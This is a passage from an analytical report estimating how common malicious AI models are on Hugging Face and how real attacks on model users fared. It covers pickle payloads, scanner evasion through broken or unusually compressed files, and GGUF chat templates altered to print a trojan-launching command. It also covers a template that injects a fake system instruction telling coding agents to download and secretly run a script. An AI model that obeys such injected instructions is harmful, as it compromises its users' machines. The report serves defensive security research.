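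Nguyen and colleagues then examined how developers' code uses a flagged model after naming it. They took 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding test code, and turned each file into a graph linking the model's name to the functions that use it. They found 195 distinct patterns that recurred across many graphs. None contained a provenance check, a step that confirms where a file came from or compares its fingerprint with a published one. Some patterns tested a condition before loading the model, but only a practical one, such as whether a copy was already on the disk.

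This is good evidence that provenance checks are rare in public code, but weaker evidence that nobody makes them. A search for recurring patterns misses practices that only a few developers follow. A company might also vet models beforehand and keep approved copies on its own server, which would leave no trace in the code. Still, the result is consistent with the tools developers use. Nguyen and colleagues point out that developers get automatic warnings about known flaws in ordinary software packages, but no comparable warning when a program loads a flagged model.

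They also checked whether the loading code would let the flagged problem take effect. Of the 554 places where a program loaded a flagged model through a route that could expose it, 553 lacked an effective safeguard by their criteria. Of the 533 that used pickle-style loading, 272 used functions that offer no safeguard and 261 left out an available one or switched it off. The 554 had already been filtered for risky routes, so the proportion doesn't apply to all uses of flagged models. The count may also overstate the danger on up-to-date machines. Since early 2025, the machine-learning framework PyTorch has by default refused to run arbitrary code from a pickle file, so leaving out the safeguard is mainly a problem with older versions.

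For an attacker who hides code in a pickle file, getting that code to run therefore looks like one of the easier conditions to meet, at least among people who write their own loading programs. The study provides much less evidence about behaviour attacks. The researchers examined the loading routes of 289 flagged models, none of which had been flagged for a backdoor. A program that loads only safetensors would also pass all of these checks even if the weights it loaded had been altered.

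### What people say they look at

Surveys of practitioners could explain why the checks are missing, but few ask directly, and the best-known work is several years old. In 2022, Jiang and colleagues documented developers' assumptions about whom to trust when reusing models. The 2023 survey of industrial practitioners described in section 1 asked whether organisations reuse other people's models at all. Nguyen and colleagues suggest surveying developers about how security affects their choice of model.

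In a newer survey, *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) showed 62 practitioners pairs of short programs that differed only in whether a safety setting was on or off, and asked how secure each program was. The setting made a statistically significant difference to the answers, so people do notice such settings when they see both versions side by side, which they never do in ordinary work. Participants were also asked whether it mattered to them that a hub scans its files. Because the survey had only 62 volunteers, reached through social media and personal contacts, it is better evidence that the settings influence people than of how many practitioners rely on them.

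Nguyen and colleagues also report that existing protections are often partial and leave much of the responsibility to the user. Someone who sees a safety option or a scanner's approval may reasonably conclude that a file is safe and stop checking, even though the protection covers only some of the ways a file can run code and none of the ways a model's behaviour can be altered.

Model publishers seem to pay little attention to the file format either. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that a majority of models on Hugging Face still used unsafe formats. Hugging Face has a tool that converts a model to safetensors and offers the result to the model's owner, who only has to accept it, but owners generally did not. According to the study, owners who do adopt safetensors often also need to delete the old pickle file, because a repository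 that contains both still exposes anyone whose software loads the pickle file.

People choosing a model for a coding agent seem to think mostly about ability and cost. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 73% matched the model to the difficulty of the task, 59% looked for specific abilities, and only 9% said that cost and usage limits did not affect them. The survey was not about where models come from, and most respondents used products from large companies, whose origin is rarely in doubt. Sixty conversions of the same Qwen model, though, have nearly the same ability and cost, so someone choosing among them has little to go on except the account name and download count.

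## How many malicious models scans of the hubs have found

How much the choice among sixty conversions matters depends on how many uploads on the hub are malicious. Published counts imply that anywhere from one in 27 to one in 45,000 repositories is malicious, and one scan found none. The counts differ mostly because people counted different things.

### Five repositories out of 226,310

The most recent large count comes from Malspark, an open-source security project that scanned Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. Düzgün (2026) reports in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the scan covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories and found five malicious ones, all containing GGUF files. The scan looked for altered chat templates and for data hidden at the end of GGUF files. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a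 Windows Trojan* that only 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF files, so about one in 45,000 of those was found to be malicious. The rate across all repositories, one in 655,000, is misleading because the scan did not look for malicious pickle files or scripts in the other three million.

Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026) describes Düzgün's method. Düzgün fetched only the beginning and end of each file, read 572,184 chat templates without running them, then removed security tests and research samples by hand. Five repositories from two accounts remained. Two hid a Windows trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of the machine, and three fed hidden instructions to AI agents.

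The total therefore depends on a manual judgement about who was attacking and who was doing research. Hugging Face seems to have agreed about the five, since it had disabled all of them by 29 November, according to *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026). The total could still be too low if an attacker labelled a repository as research.

The number of repositories fits other counts. There were 156,838 with GGUF files in January, and Fogel and colleagues found roughly 180,000 in April. The number of templates is harder to interpret, because it is less than a third of the 1.8 million GGUF files they counted. The gap may be harmless, since uploaders often split a large model across several files and only the first needs a template. But if the scan read only some of the files in each repository, it could have missed an attacker who altered only one of ten compressed versions.

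The January figure comes from a similar study at Splunk, which makes software for searching large volumes of machine data. For *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson read the first 20 megabytes or so of GGUF files on Hugging Face. Removing duplicates left about 1,200 distinct entries, and then roughly 50 unique templates worth inspecting. The main warning sign was a mismatch between the template shown on the repository's page and the one inside the file, which the runtime applies. Hodgkinson found mismatches, but they were differences in style or structure, or came from uploaders targeting a different runtime, and none of the templates was malicious.

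At Malspark's rate, Hodgkinson should have found about 3.5 malicious repositories, and the chance of finding none would have been only 3%. But that calculation treats Malspark's five repositories as independent, and they came from two attackers. At a rate of two attackers per 226,310 repositories, the expected number of attackers in Hodgkinson's data is 1.4, and the chance of finding none is 25%. The two results are therefore compatible even if nothing changed between January and November. The rate is also fragile, because a third attacker who uploaded fifty copies of one file would have raised it elevenfold in a day.

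### Why other counts run into the thousands

The security company Protect AI scans Hugging Face's models in partnership with the hub. According to its *4M Models Scanned*, by 1 April 2025 the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and identified 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. That is about seven issues per flagged model and one flagged model per 27 repositories.

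Protect AI treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe "regardless of intent", reasoning that attackers can disguise harmful code as ordinary code. This rule is sensible for deciding what to load, but it makes the total nearly useless as a count of attacks.

The company's earlier count had the same problem. Protect AI's *Taking Security at Face Value* covered more than 400,000 models in 2024 and found 3,354 that used functions able to run arbitrary code. It identified only a few as likely attacks, such as models from accounts imitating Meta and a model with a hidden layer that downloaded and ran a program. The later report flagged fifteen times as many models, but by then Protect AI had also scanned several times as many, added four detection modules and covered more file formats.

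Journalists have interpreted the rise as growth in malicious models. The Next Web (2026) wrote in May 2026 that the problem had "scaled" and cited the 352,000 issues, a figure by then more than a year old. The database behind that figure does not give a stable total. The 16,977 flagged models that Nguyen and colleagues took from it in January 2026 were a third of the number Protect AI had announced nine months earlier. Deleted repositories and a narrower definition of a flagged model could each explain part of the difference.

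JFrog (2025), a company that sells software supply-chain security, examined every model that Hugging Face's pickle scanning had marked "unsafe" and concluded that more than 96% were false positives. A common cause was a standard Python function that looks up part of a program by name, which image-recognition models use routinely. More than 28,000 other models carried the weaker label "suspicious", including a legitimate one with three million monthly downloads. JFrog published these figures to launch its own scanner, so it had a commercial reason to make existing ones look bad, but the figures do fit Protect AI's description of its own rule.

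The remaining 4% are not all attacks. JFrog's example of a dangerous model that other scanners had underrated was one with "clear malicious intent" that opened the Windows calculator. The model belonged to an account called MustEr. In an earlier report, *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, JFrog had identified another model from that account as an upload by its own research team, so the example was probably JFrog's own demonstration.

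### Demonstrations, bounty hunters and attackers

Besides honest models in unsafe formats, the counts include three kinds of upload with a deliberate payload: open demonstrations, bounty hunters' files and real attacks. One demonstration repository, titled *Security Research*, holds files of 128 bytes each, with a warning that they are benign but may crash programs that load them. Bounty hunters earn rewards by finding ways past a scanner. Huntr, a bounty programme that works with Protect AI, began rewarding reports about flaws in model files in October 2024 and had received more than 200 by the following spring. Bounty hunters have the same reason as criminals to hide the payload, so their files can look like attacks even when nobody intends to use them.

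In its 2024 report, JFrog counted around 100 models with harmful payloads, after removing false positives, but added that researchers and bounty hunters were behind most "malicious" payloads on the hub. Kowatek's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*, a repost of a news article, reports that JFrog considered 10 of the models "truly malicious" because they compromised users' security when loaded.

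Even a close look may not settle whether an uploader meant harm. One model JFrog found connected the victim's machine to an outside server and gave that server control. The server's address belonged to a South Korean research network, and a nearly identical model carried a note telling people not to download it. JFrog let a decoy machine with fake passwords connect to the server, but nobody sent a command, and the connection dropped after a day. The uploaders may well have been researchers, but users had complained about another model from one of the accounts, and the payload was dangerous whoever wrote it.

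The same uncertainty came up a year later. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two models that looked like proofs of concept to the security company ReversingLabs. One had a name similar to those of models JFrog had found, and both opened the same kind of connection.

Academic researchers have tried to measure harm more directly than a format check does. MalHug, a tool by Zhao and colleagues, traces whether content in a model file flows into a dangerous function, and Casey and colleagues tested whether a payload runs during loading. These definitions exclude most legitimate pickle files, but they don't distinguish a researcher's payload from a criminal's. Nguyen and colleagues point out that tools like MalHug can detect only patterns specified in advance. The figure of 45,000 repositories that execute code on loading, mentioned in section 1,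 comes from a study that used a much broader definition, so it is weak evidence of malice.

The table sets out the main counts by what each one measured.

| Count | What it covered | What counted as a hit | Hits | Judged to be real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, 2024 | More than 400,000 models | Functions that can run arbitrary code | 3,354 | A few likely ones |
| Protect AI, April 2025 | 1.41 million repositories | Anything unsafe or suspicious, whatever the intent | 51,700 models | No figure |
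| JFrog, 2024 | Models on Hugging Face, mainly PyTorch and TensorFlow | A harmful payload, after removing false positives | About 100 | 10 |
| Hodgkinson, January 2026 | 156,838 GGUF models | A template with hidden or undisclosed instructions | 0 | 0 |
| Düzgün, November 2026 | 226,310 GGUF repositories | A malicious template or hidden program, after removing research | 5 | 5 |

Counting only real attacks nearly closes the gap. Hugging Face had at least 400,000 models in 2024, so the ten real attacks JFrog found amount to at most one in 40,000 models. Verma and Patel's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a later JFrog count of 400 models with malicious code out of more than a million. If one in ten of those was a real attack, as in 2024, the rate would be about one in 25,000. Together with Malspark's result, these rates suggest that between two and four repositories per 100,000 are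 malicious at any one time.

The agreement is partly luck, because JFrog looked mainly for code in older formats and Malspark for altered GGUF files. A hub-wide total should include both kinds of attack. The one-in-ten share also comes from a single sample of about 100 models. Attacks probably make up well under one in a thousand uploads, but the data cannot support a more precise estimate.

The share of repositories that are malicious also differs from the chance that a given download is malicious. The five repositories drew 2,428 downloads within a week of the first upload, while a typical obscure upload gets about 50 in total. But most downloads go to established repositories. Longpre and colleagues recorded an average of about 8 million downloads a week over five years, and the current weekly total is almost certainly higher, so the five accounted for fewer than one in 3,000 downloads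 that week. Their share would be higher among people who download only GGUF files.

### What a one-day scan misses

Düzgün's scan recorded what was on the hub on one day, so it missed everything that Hugging Face had already removed. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found malware in a repository that imitated an OpenAI release, and Hugging Face took the repository down (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). The Hacker News (2026) reports that further analysis turned up six more repositories with a similar loader. At least four of the six had "GGUF" in their names. That makes seven repositories in one episode, more than the entire November count. The scan would probably have passed over the six even if they had stayed online, because the malware arrived through a Python script.

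How many attacks a snapshot misses depends on how long malicious repositories stay up. If the numbers are steady, the number present on any day equals the number that arrive each day multiplied by the average number of days they last:

number present = arrivals per day × average lifetime in days

A snapshot containing five malicious repositories is consistent with very different arrival rates, depending on how long each repository lasts. If they last one day on average, about five arrive each day, or 1,800 a year. The two models that ReversingLabs found had apparently gone unnoticed for more than eight months. If the average were eight months, only seven or eight would arrive each year.

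The attackers had uploaded all five repositories between 21 and 24 November, so none was more than five days old when Düzgün ran the scan. If such repositories usually lasted for months, the scan should have found some older ones. Attackers may have only just started using this method, in which case the November figure is higher than a typical day's would have been earlier in the year. Or similar repositories may have been appearing all year and disappearing within days, in which case the scan caught only the latest few. Two attackers are too few to tell which explanation is right.

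Results also depend on when a repository is scanned. Cornelißen notes that the two repositories with the trojan had clean templates until 26 November, the day of the scan. A check of only the templates a day earlier would have found three malicious repositories instead of five. The hidden program was in the files from the start, so a check of the file endings could have found it sooner.

A few days later, attackers posted thousands of pages on the hub that had little to do with models. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that JFrog found at least 3,501 malicious Spaces (pages for hosting demos) and at least 201 model repositories, with most of the activity on 29 and 30 November. The pages sent people looking for game cheats to another website, which tricked them into installing malware. Some of the model repositories were empty.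 Counting all 201 as malicious models would give a total forty times Malspark's, but the attack did not require anyone to load a model. JFrog thinks the attackers expect their pages to last only a couple of days. It discovered one batch, from around 25 November, through a Hugging Face link to a repository that did not exist.

The scan also covered only one hub. On 29 November, one of the five malicious files was still available from Ollama's library. Cornelißen confirmed that its fingerprint matched the file in Düzgün's report.

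Some malicious files evade scans. The two models that ReversingLabs found passed Hugging Face's pickle scan because their uploader had compressed them unusually and included a deliberately broken pickle file. According to Pillar Security, a company that studies template attacks, the poisoned GGUF files from the tests on eighteen models passed every automated scan on Hugging Face. The hub's flags are therefore almost no evidence of how common malicious templates were before 2026. Düzgün's scan also has a gap. Local Model Watch reports that it did not fetch the part of the file containing the weights, where Düzgün hid data in laboratory tests.

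### Backdoors in the weights

None of these scans could have found a backdoor in a model's weights. The scanners look for code, suspicious templates and irregularities in a file's structure, but backdoored weights can differ from clean ones only in their numbers. Protect AI's database has a category called "backdoor", but it refers to changes in the model's architecture (the sequence of calculations that uses the weights), which are visible in the file.

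A standard rule of thumb shows how much a result of zero can support. If someone checks n models and finds nothing, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If the check recognises only a fraction s of malicious models, the limit becomes

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / (n × s)

For Hodgkinson's 156,838 models, the limit is one in 52,000 if the inspection would have recognised every malicious template, and one in 5,200 if it would have recognised one in ten. For backdoors in weights, s is zero in every scan described here, so the scans set no limit on how common such backdoors are, however many models they cover.

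The claim "none found in the wild" therefore has to rest on other evidence, such as incident reports and tests of how models behave. The lack of known cases is fairly good evidence that crude backdoors, which fire often and do something obvious, are rare in popular models, because many people would run into them. It is much weaker evidence against a backdoor with a trigger that only one organisation uses, since even the victim might see only a bad answer or a strange command.

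Reports of real attacks often fail to distinguish altered weights from malicious code. Verma and Patel warn about backdoors that exist as statistical patterns in the weights and write that real incidents on Hugging Face have highlighted the risk. But the figure they cite is for the 400 models JFrog found, which contained malicious code. Only one of their four case studies describes altered models reaching users in a way that might involve weights. It is a 2023 entry in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, about attackers exploiting insecure registries where companies store packaged software. Verma and Patel name no model, trigger or victim in their summary of it, so it is weak evidence that anyone outside research has used a backdoor in weights.

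Every attack in these counts whose method can be identified used ordinary code or altered templates. The closest to an exception is the Qwen model that tried to contact an Alibaba server, though it is unclear whether anyone intended that. Cohere found the behaviour by running the model, which hub scans do not do.

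## What reported attacks on model users achieved

Scans show how many attackers have placed a malicious model on a hub, which is only one of the six conditions. Reports on individual attacks give some evidence on the other five, because investigators usually describe what the model offered, what the victim had to do and how long the file stayed online. Four cases since 2025 are documented in enough detail to examine those conditions: a fake OpenAI release, two accounts that published altered GGUF files, a pair of models known as nullifAI, and a tiny file posing as a Qwen2 model. None of the investigators identified a confirmed victim.

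### A fake OpenAI release

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. In early May an account called Open-OSS published an imitation under the same model name. Its description linked to OpenAI's real documentation and copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, except for an added instruction to set up the model by running a script from the repository. On Windows the script installed a program that steals passwords, according to HiddenLayer, which found the repository on 7 May.

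People who want Privacy Filter probably handle other people's personal data, so the name was a good choice for reaching valuable computers. The program collected saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, remote-access keys and screenshots. It also took session cookies, the small files that keep a browser logged in, which can let a thief into an account without the password or a second login step. In an isolated test environment, HiddenLayer saw the program send data to the attackers' server. The attackers therefore probably gained extensive access through any Windows computer where the program ran.

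Getting it to run was harder. Someone who downloaded the files but ignored the instruction was safe. On macOS and Linux the script failed without showing an error. On Windows the installer asked for administrator rights through the standard system prompt, which gave the victim another chance to refuse.

The page showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, but these figures are almost useless for estimating the number of victims. The downloads averaged about 13,600 an hour, while the Qwen3.5 model that Lambert and Brand followed, which came from one of the most popular developers in the world, averaged about 4,900 an hour in its first week. The likes look even more suspicious, because 657 of the 667 accounts had names in one of two patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. HiddenLayer first called the downloads "likely artificially inflated", then changed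 "likely" to "almost certainly" after analysing the likes.

If the same share of downloads as likes was genuine (10 in 667), about 3,700 downloads were real. This is only a guess. The true share may be lower, because downloads are easier to fake than likes, which require an account, or higher, because some of the 657 names may belong to real people. Only downloaders who then ran the script on Windows could have become victims.

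Some press coverage ignored all this. Fadilpašić, in *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face*, wrote that the criminals had distributed the malware to more than 240,000 computers, but Хакер's *Фальшивый репозиторий OpenAI в Hugging Face занял первое место в рейтинге* (2026) reported that the real scale was unclear.

It is also uncertain whether the fake popularity attracted real users. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) describes two field experiments in which researchers raised the apparent popularity of software projects, in one case by inflating the download counts of Python packages. Neither had a detectable effect on how many people then adopted the software. But the researchers kept their manipulation modest, and they warn that larger manipulation, or coding agents that choose software themselves, could give a different result. The experiments are weak evidence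 about the fake OpenAI repository because it reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, where people could come across it without searching for it.

The fake OpenAI release's popularity probably shortened the attack. On 24 April, 13 days before HiddenLayer's discovery, another account had uploaded six repositories named as versions of Qwen, DeepSeek and other popular models. They contained a nearly identical script that fetched its instructions from the same address. HiddenLayer found these six only while investigating the fake OpenAI release, which had been climbing the rankings for less than a day. It gives no download counts for them. If they were as obscure as most uploads, the attackers had to choose between reaching few victims over weeks and reaching more within hours.

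The attackers had prepared for a longer campaign than they were able to run. Their script read its instructions from a public text-sharing site, so they could change the malware without editing the repository. The malware also checked for signs that it was running on a researcher's machine. One of the attackers' web addresses had served another program, which contacted a server known from an earlier campaign through npm, the main public registry of JavaScript code. The Hacker News reports that only Silver Fox, a Chinese hacking group, uses the malware in the npm campaign. HiddenLayer calls the two campaigns only "possibly linked". If they are, experienced criminals were trying out model hubs as another way to spread malware they already spread by other means.

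### A model armed after upload

The five malicious GGUF repositories that Düzgün's scan found in November 2026 came from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid, which used different methods.

Mir2k uploaded two models, on 22 and 24 November. Each file contained a Windows trojan after the end of the weights, in a part that runtimes do not read, so the model loaded and answered normally. On 26 November the attacker replaced the original, clean chat templates with templates containing an instruction to begin every answer with a command. Loading the model or chatting with it did not infect the user's computer, but running that command would extract the trojan from the model file and start it.

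These dates come from Faisal, and Cornelißen gives the same ones. The early files already contained the trojan and lacked only the command to start it, but 黃 (2026) wrote in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保* that they were completely clean. Anyone who downloaded a file on 23 November and relied on that article would have kept the malware on their disk.

The Mir2k account was new, but its two models were downloaded far more than the roughly 50 times that is usual for an obscure upload. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that one had 1,488 downloads by 27 November and the other had 458. Nobody has published an analysis of whether these counts were inflated, as the fake OpenAI repository's almost certainly were. If they are genuine, the reason is probably that both models were advertised as "uncensored", meaning that someone had removed their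 tendency to refuse certain requests. The original developers rarely publish such versions, so people who want one expect to get it from a stranger, and the stranger has no official file to compete with.

On 22 November, Mir2k also created twelve empty repositories named after expected models, such as Qwen4-27B. Interest in a model peaks almost immediately after its release, so a page that already had the right name could attract hurried visitors on the first day. Hugging Face disabled the account's models before this plan could work.

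The attacker seems to have made a mistake by waiting until 26 November to give the templates a command that started the trojan. Updating the repository doesn't change files people have already downloaded, so everyone who downloaded earlier got a trojan with nothing to start it. The attacker may have wanted the uploads to pass early checks, or may not have had a working command yet. The first template with this command looked for the model file in one fixed folder. About nine hours later the attacker replaced it with one that searched more widely, presumably because the first would fail for anyone who kept their models elsewhere.

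Cornelißen reports that the trojan could not read passwords protected by a newer form of encryption in the Chrome browser, and ThreatRoundup notes that one of its methods for gaining extra rights was broken. But it also mined cryptocurrency while the computer was idle, so even a victim with no wallet or saved passwords was worth something to the attacker. For this kind of malware, reach is close to certain on any infected machine with an internet connection.

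### From 1,946 downloads to infections

Düzgün points out that Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, so Mir2k's 1,946 downloads are only an upper limit on how many users had the files by 27 November. The number of infections is unknown. The table estimates it from the reported downloads, using low, middle and high guesses for the percentage at each step.

| Step | Assumed share (low / middle / high) | Low | Middle | High |
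|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads by 27 November | Reported, not assumed | 1,946 | 1,946 | 1,946 |
| Downloaded after the template changed | 10% / 23% / 50% | 195 | 448 | 973 |
| Separate people who opened the model | 30% / 50% / 90% | 58 | 224 | 876 |
| Used Windows | 50% / 60% / 80% | 29 | 134 | 701 |
| Saw the command | 20% / 60% / 90% | 6 | 81 | 631 |
| Ran the command | 1% / 5% / 25% | 0.06 | 4 | 158 |

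The middle guesses give about four infections, or one for every 480 downloads. Under the low guesses, probably nobody was infected, and under the high ones, about 160 people were.

The 23% is based on the assumption that downloads arrived at a steady pace and that the more popular model was the one uploaded on 22 November. That model was online for about five days before the count on 27 November and had an armed template for one of them, so about 20% of its downloads would have included the armed template. The other was online for three days and armed for one, which gives 33%. The two together account for roughly 450 armed downloads. The later figures fit a steady pace. All five malicious repositories together gained about 400 downloads a day up to 27 November and 379 the next day, when the total Faisal reports was 2,807.

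All of those late downloads came after the change. If Mir2k received the same share of the 379 as of the earlier total, about 300 more people or programs downloaded an armed file, and the middle estimate rises from four infections to about seven. Some of the 300 were probably security researchers and journalists who had read Düzgün's report and wanted to look at the file.

A user would see the command only if the runtime used the template in the file and the model followed the instruction. Ollama, for example, uses the file's template only for some models. The small models in Fogel and colleagues' agent test often failed to follow hidden instructions through, but printing a fixed line is easier than carrying out a task, so the true rate may be nearer the high guess.

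The share of people who ran the command is the most uncertain figure, and there is no direct evidence for it. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command, but their agent was already working on their task and they only had to click. A Mir2k user had to copy a line from the chat and run it in another program. Criminals use this trick elsewhere. TechRadar reported that the game-cheat pages of late November relied on it, but visitors to those pages wanted to install something. A user who asks a chatbot for a recipe and gets a system command above the answer has no obvious reason to run it, and the same line appears above every answer, which looks stranger each time.

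That suggests a rate of a few per cent or less for experienced users. Beginners who run models at home may be easier to fool, because they often have to paste in commands to get the software working. 黃 describes the line as resembling a technical fix, which is what such a user might be looking for.

Düzgün found that antivirus programs and Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the files, but something might still have stopped the trojan once it started. The table leaves out that possibility, so its estimates are a little too high.

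### Templates aimed at coding agents

The other account, timdedid, tried to remove the need for a person to run something. On 21 and 22 November it published three repositories advertised to security professionals. If the user's latest message contained the words "What is", the repositories' templates inserted a fake system instruction telling any agent that could run commands to download a script and run it out of sight.

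Pillar Security demonstrated hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025, and Düzgün describes the November repositories as real attacks that use this technique. The earliest reported malicious use came about 16 months after the public demonstration.

The trigger was almost certain to fire, because so many questions contain those two words. The other conditions were much harder to meet. The victim had to connect the model to an agent harness on Windows, the model had to follow the instruction, and the harness had to allow the command. The surveys in section 3 suggest that the last condition was not a great obstacle. The model itself was a greater one. One repository was named as if it held Qwen3.8, but ThreatRoundup reports that all three held the same copy of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights, far fewer than Ollama recommends for coding agents. Someone who tried to use it for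 real work would probably have given up quickly, although a single session was enough for the attack.

The attack also required a working script. The attacker had put one on someone else's website, but Düzgün could not recover it, so nobody knows what it did or whether it was still there when people began downloading the models. If the website's owner had already deleted it, the attack would have failed for every victim.

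The three repositories had 482 downloads on Hugging Face by 27 November. Removing them did not end the campaign, because timdedid had also published the model in Ollama's library. That copy had 173 downloads when Cornelißen checked it on 29 November. Its matching fingerprint proves that the file contained the altered template but not that Ollama used it, so those downloads are weaker evidence of exposure than the 482 on Hugging Face.

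### Two probable tests

The nullifAI models stayed online for eight months and came closest to meeting the survival condition, but they were the furthest from meeting the other conditions. ReversingLabs reported them to Hugging Face on 20 January 2025, and Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours. Their code could adapt to Windows, Linux or macOS.

The models were unlikely to attract victims. One repository's name was a long string of zeros and the other was called "ballr7", and neither imitated a model that anyone might want. PyTorch's default loading function could not open the models because of the unusual compression that had got them past the scanner, so a victim would have had to unpack them some other way. This fits ReversingLabs' view that they were a test.

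Help Net Security cites JFrog's objection that models uploaded by researchers usually demonstrate a weakness without doing harm, whereas these handed over control of the machine. That makes the upload reckless, but it is weak evidence of a criminal purpose, because a criminal wants downloads and the uploaders did nothing to attract any. The method worked when ReversingLabs tested it with its own harmless file, which had the same kind of damage. The code at the start ran before the loading program reached the damaged part and reported an error.

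*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a more recent case. Someone uploaded the model on 27 March 2026, and the investigators reported it to Hugging Face three days later. Its settings file described a Qwen2 language model that would need about 300 megabytes of weights, but the weights file was 10.2 kilobytes and contained only code that connected the victim's machine to a rented server in Singapore. Each of Hugging Face's scanners had either reported no issue or not yet finished.

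A victim only had to load the file, which is less than any of the other cases required. But the attack probably also depended on the victim having an old version of PyTorch or a disabled safeguard. The attacker's server also had to be listening when the file was loaded, and the investigators do not report whether it was.

The investigators classified the upload as malicious and called it the first confirmed use of this method of evading the scanners against a real platform. The evidence fits a test at least as well as an attack. The file was hosted by an organisation called LQCTestingSpace in a repository called lqc_model, so somebody searching for Qwen by name would not have found it. The uploader revised the repository 12 times in two days, which the investigators read as an attacker refining the payload, but a researcher or bounty hunter checking which version got past the scanners would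 have done the same. The 108 downloads could easily include the uploader's own attempts and automated programs that fetch every new model.

*Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a model found on the Hugging Face hub in May 2026 that read sensitive files and contacted outside servers when it was loaded. Hugging Face had already marked it as unsafe, but people could still download it. Its name began with "test", so it may have been an experiment.

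### Time online and confirmed victims

The table shows what each attack required of the victim and what is known about its outcome. The six repositories related to the fake OpenAI release have their own row because they lasted much longer.

| Case | Time online | Downloads shown | What the victim had to do | Confirmed victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-OSS/privacy-filter, May 2026 | Under 18 hours when HiddenLayer recorded the counts | 244,000, almost certainly inflated | Run a script on Windows | None reported |
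| Six related repositories, April 2026 | About 13 days before discovery | Not published | Run a script on Windows | None reported |
| Mir2k, November 2026 | Four to seven days, armed for the last two or three | 1,946 by 27 November | Copy a printed command and run it on Windows | None reported |
| timdedid, November 2026 | About a week on Hugging Face, longer on Ollama | 482, plus 173 on Ollama | Connect the model to an agent that could run commands | None reported |
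| nullifAI, found January 2025 | More than eight months | Not published | Unpack and load a file that the default function could not open | None reported |
| Fake Qwen2, March 2026 | Three days before it was reported | 108 | Load the file without PyTorch's current safeguard | None reported |

The empty last column is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose N people were infected and each had an independent chance r of realising it and saying so publicly. The chance that nobody spoke up is

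P(silence) = (1 − r)^N

which falls below 5% once N is greater than about 3/r. If one victim in a hundred would come forward, silence is therefore compatible with up to 300 infections. Even the high estimate for Mir2k, 158 victims, would produce no public report about 20% of the time.

The true value of r may well be below one in a hundred. A stolen password can go unused for weeks, and the victim then has to connect the loss to a model they tried once. The malware from the fake OpenAI release made that connection harder to see by deleting the scheduled task that had launched it. Most articles about these cases also appeared within days, before many victims could have noticed anything. But the lack of public complaints is evidence against the largest claims. If the fake release had infected 240,000 computers and only one owner in 10,000 had complained publicly, there would have been 24 complaints.

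Incident reports are an even poorer guide to undetected attacks. The investigators found the files by watching the trending list, reading templates across the whole hub or running automated scans for suspicious code. None of them mentions starting from a victim's complaint. These methods would miss backdoors in the weights and any malicious file that an intruder sent directly to one company. A company that found such a file might also prefer not to disclose it.

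Most of the investigators also benefit from making the danger look serious. ReversingLabs wrote that its own product had flagged the nullifAI models and ended its report by inviting readers to contact the company about protection. Düzgün released a scanning tool with the November findings, under a headline that described 2,428 downloads as more than 2,400 "victims". Cornelißen criticised the headline and noted that Düzgün's own text contradicts it.

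Technical findings can be right even if whoever reports them has a commercial interest. Outsiders can check a file's fingerprint, as Cornelißen did with the copy on Ollama, and HiddenLayer itself said that the most impressive number in its report was probably fake. Victim numbers are much harder to check because the best evidence is in the hubs' private logs. Counting at most one download per user per day, as Longpre and colleagues did with Hugging Face's records, would remove many of the repeat downloads from the totals for the fake OpenAI release and for Mir2k, but none of the reports includes such a count.

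## Whether a trusted source can be turned against its users

The attackers in the reported cases published from accounts with no following, so they had to attract downloads with a borrowed name, a tempting label or a faked download count. Someone who could change a model that people already use would not need to. The Qwen3.5 model that Lambert and Brand tracked averaged about 117,000 downloads a day in its first week. At the worked example's 0.003 victims per download, controlling that repository for one day would produce about 350 victims, compared with 2.7 for the criminal's whole campaign. The real number would probably be lower, because many downloads are repeats or automated and more people might notice a change to a popular model.

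The developer has that control from the start, but an outsider could gain it by stealing a publisher's credentials, taking over an account name that its owner has abandoned, or breaking into the hub.

### Leaked access tokens

A program that publishes to Hugging Face usually identifies itself with an access token, a string of characters that works in place of a password. Developers sometimes publish code with their tokens still in it. In November 2023 Lasso Security, which sells security for AI systems, searched GitHub and Hugging Face for tokens exposed in this way. Lanyado (2023), in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, reports that 1,681 of them still worked. Of these, 655 let the holder change repositories, including 77 that gave this access to an organisation's repositories.

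The organisations included Meta, which publishes Llama 2, and the research groups behind the open models Bloom and Pythia. All three had models with millions of downloads. To show that the access was real, Lanyado created a repository called "test" on Meta's page. Lasso Security had an interest in a dramatic result, but whether a token works is not a matter of judgement. The result is strong evidence that in 2023 a patient criminal using a search engine could have met both the placement and selection conditions. Lanyado does not report that anyone did. Meta, Google, Microsoft and others cancelled their tokens on the day they heard.

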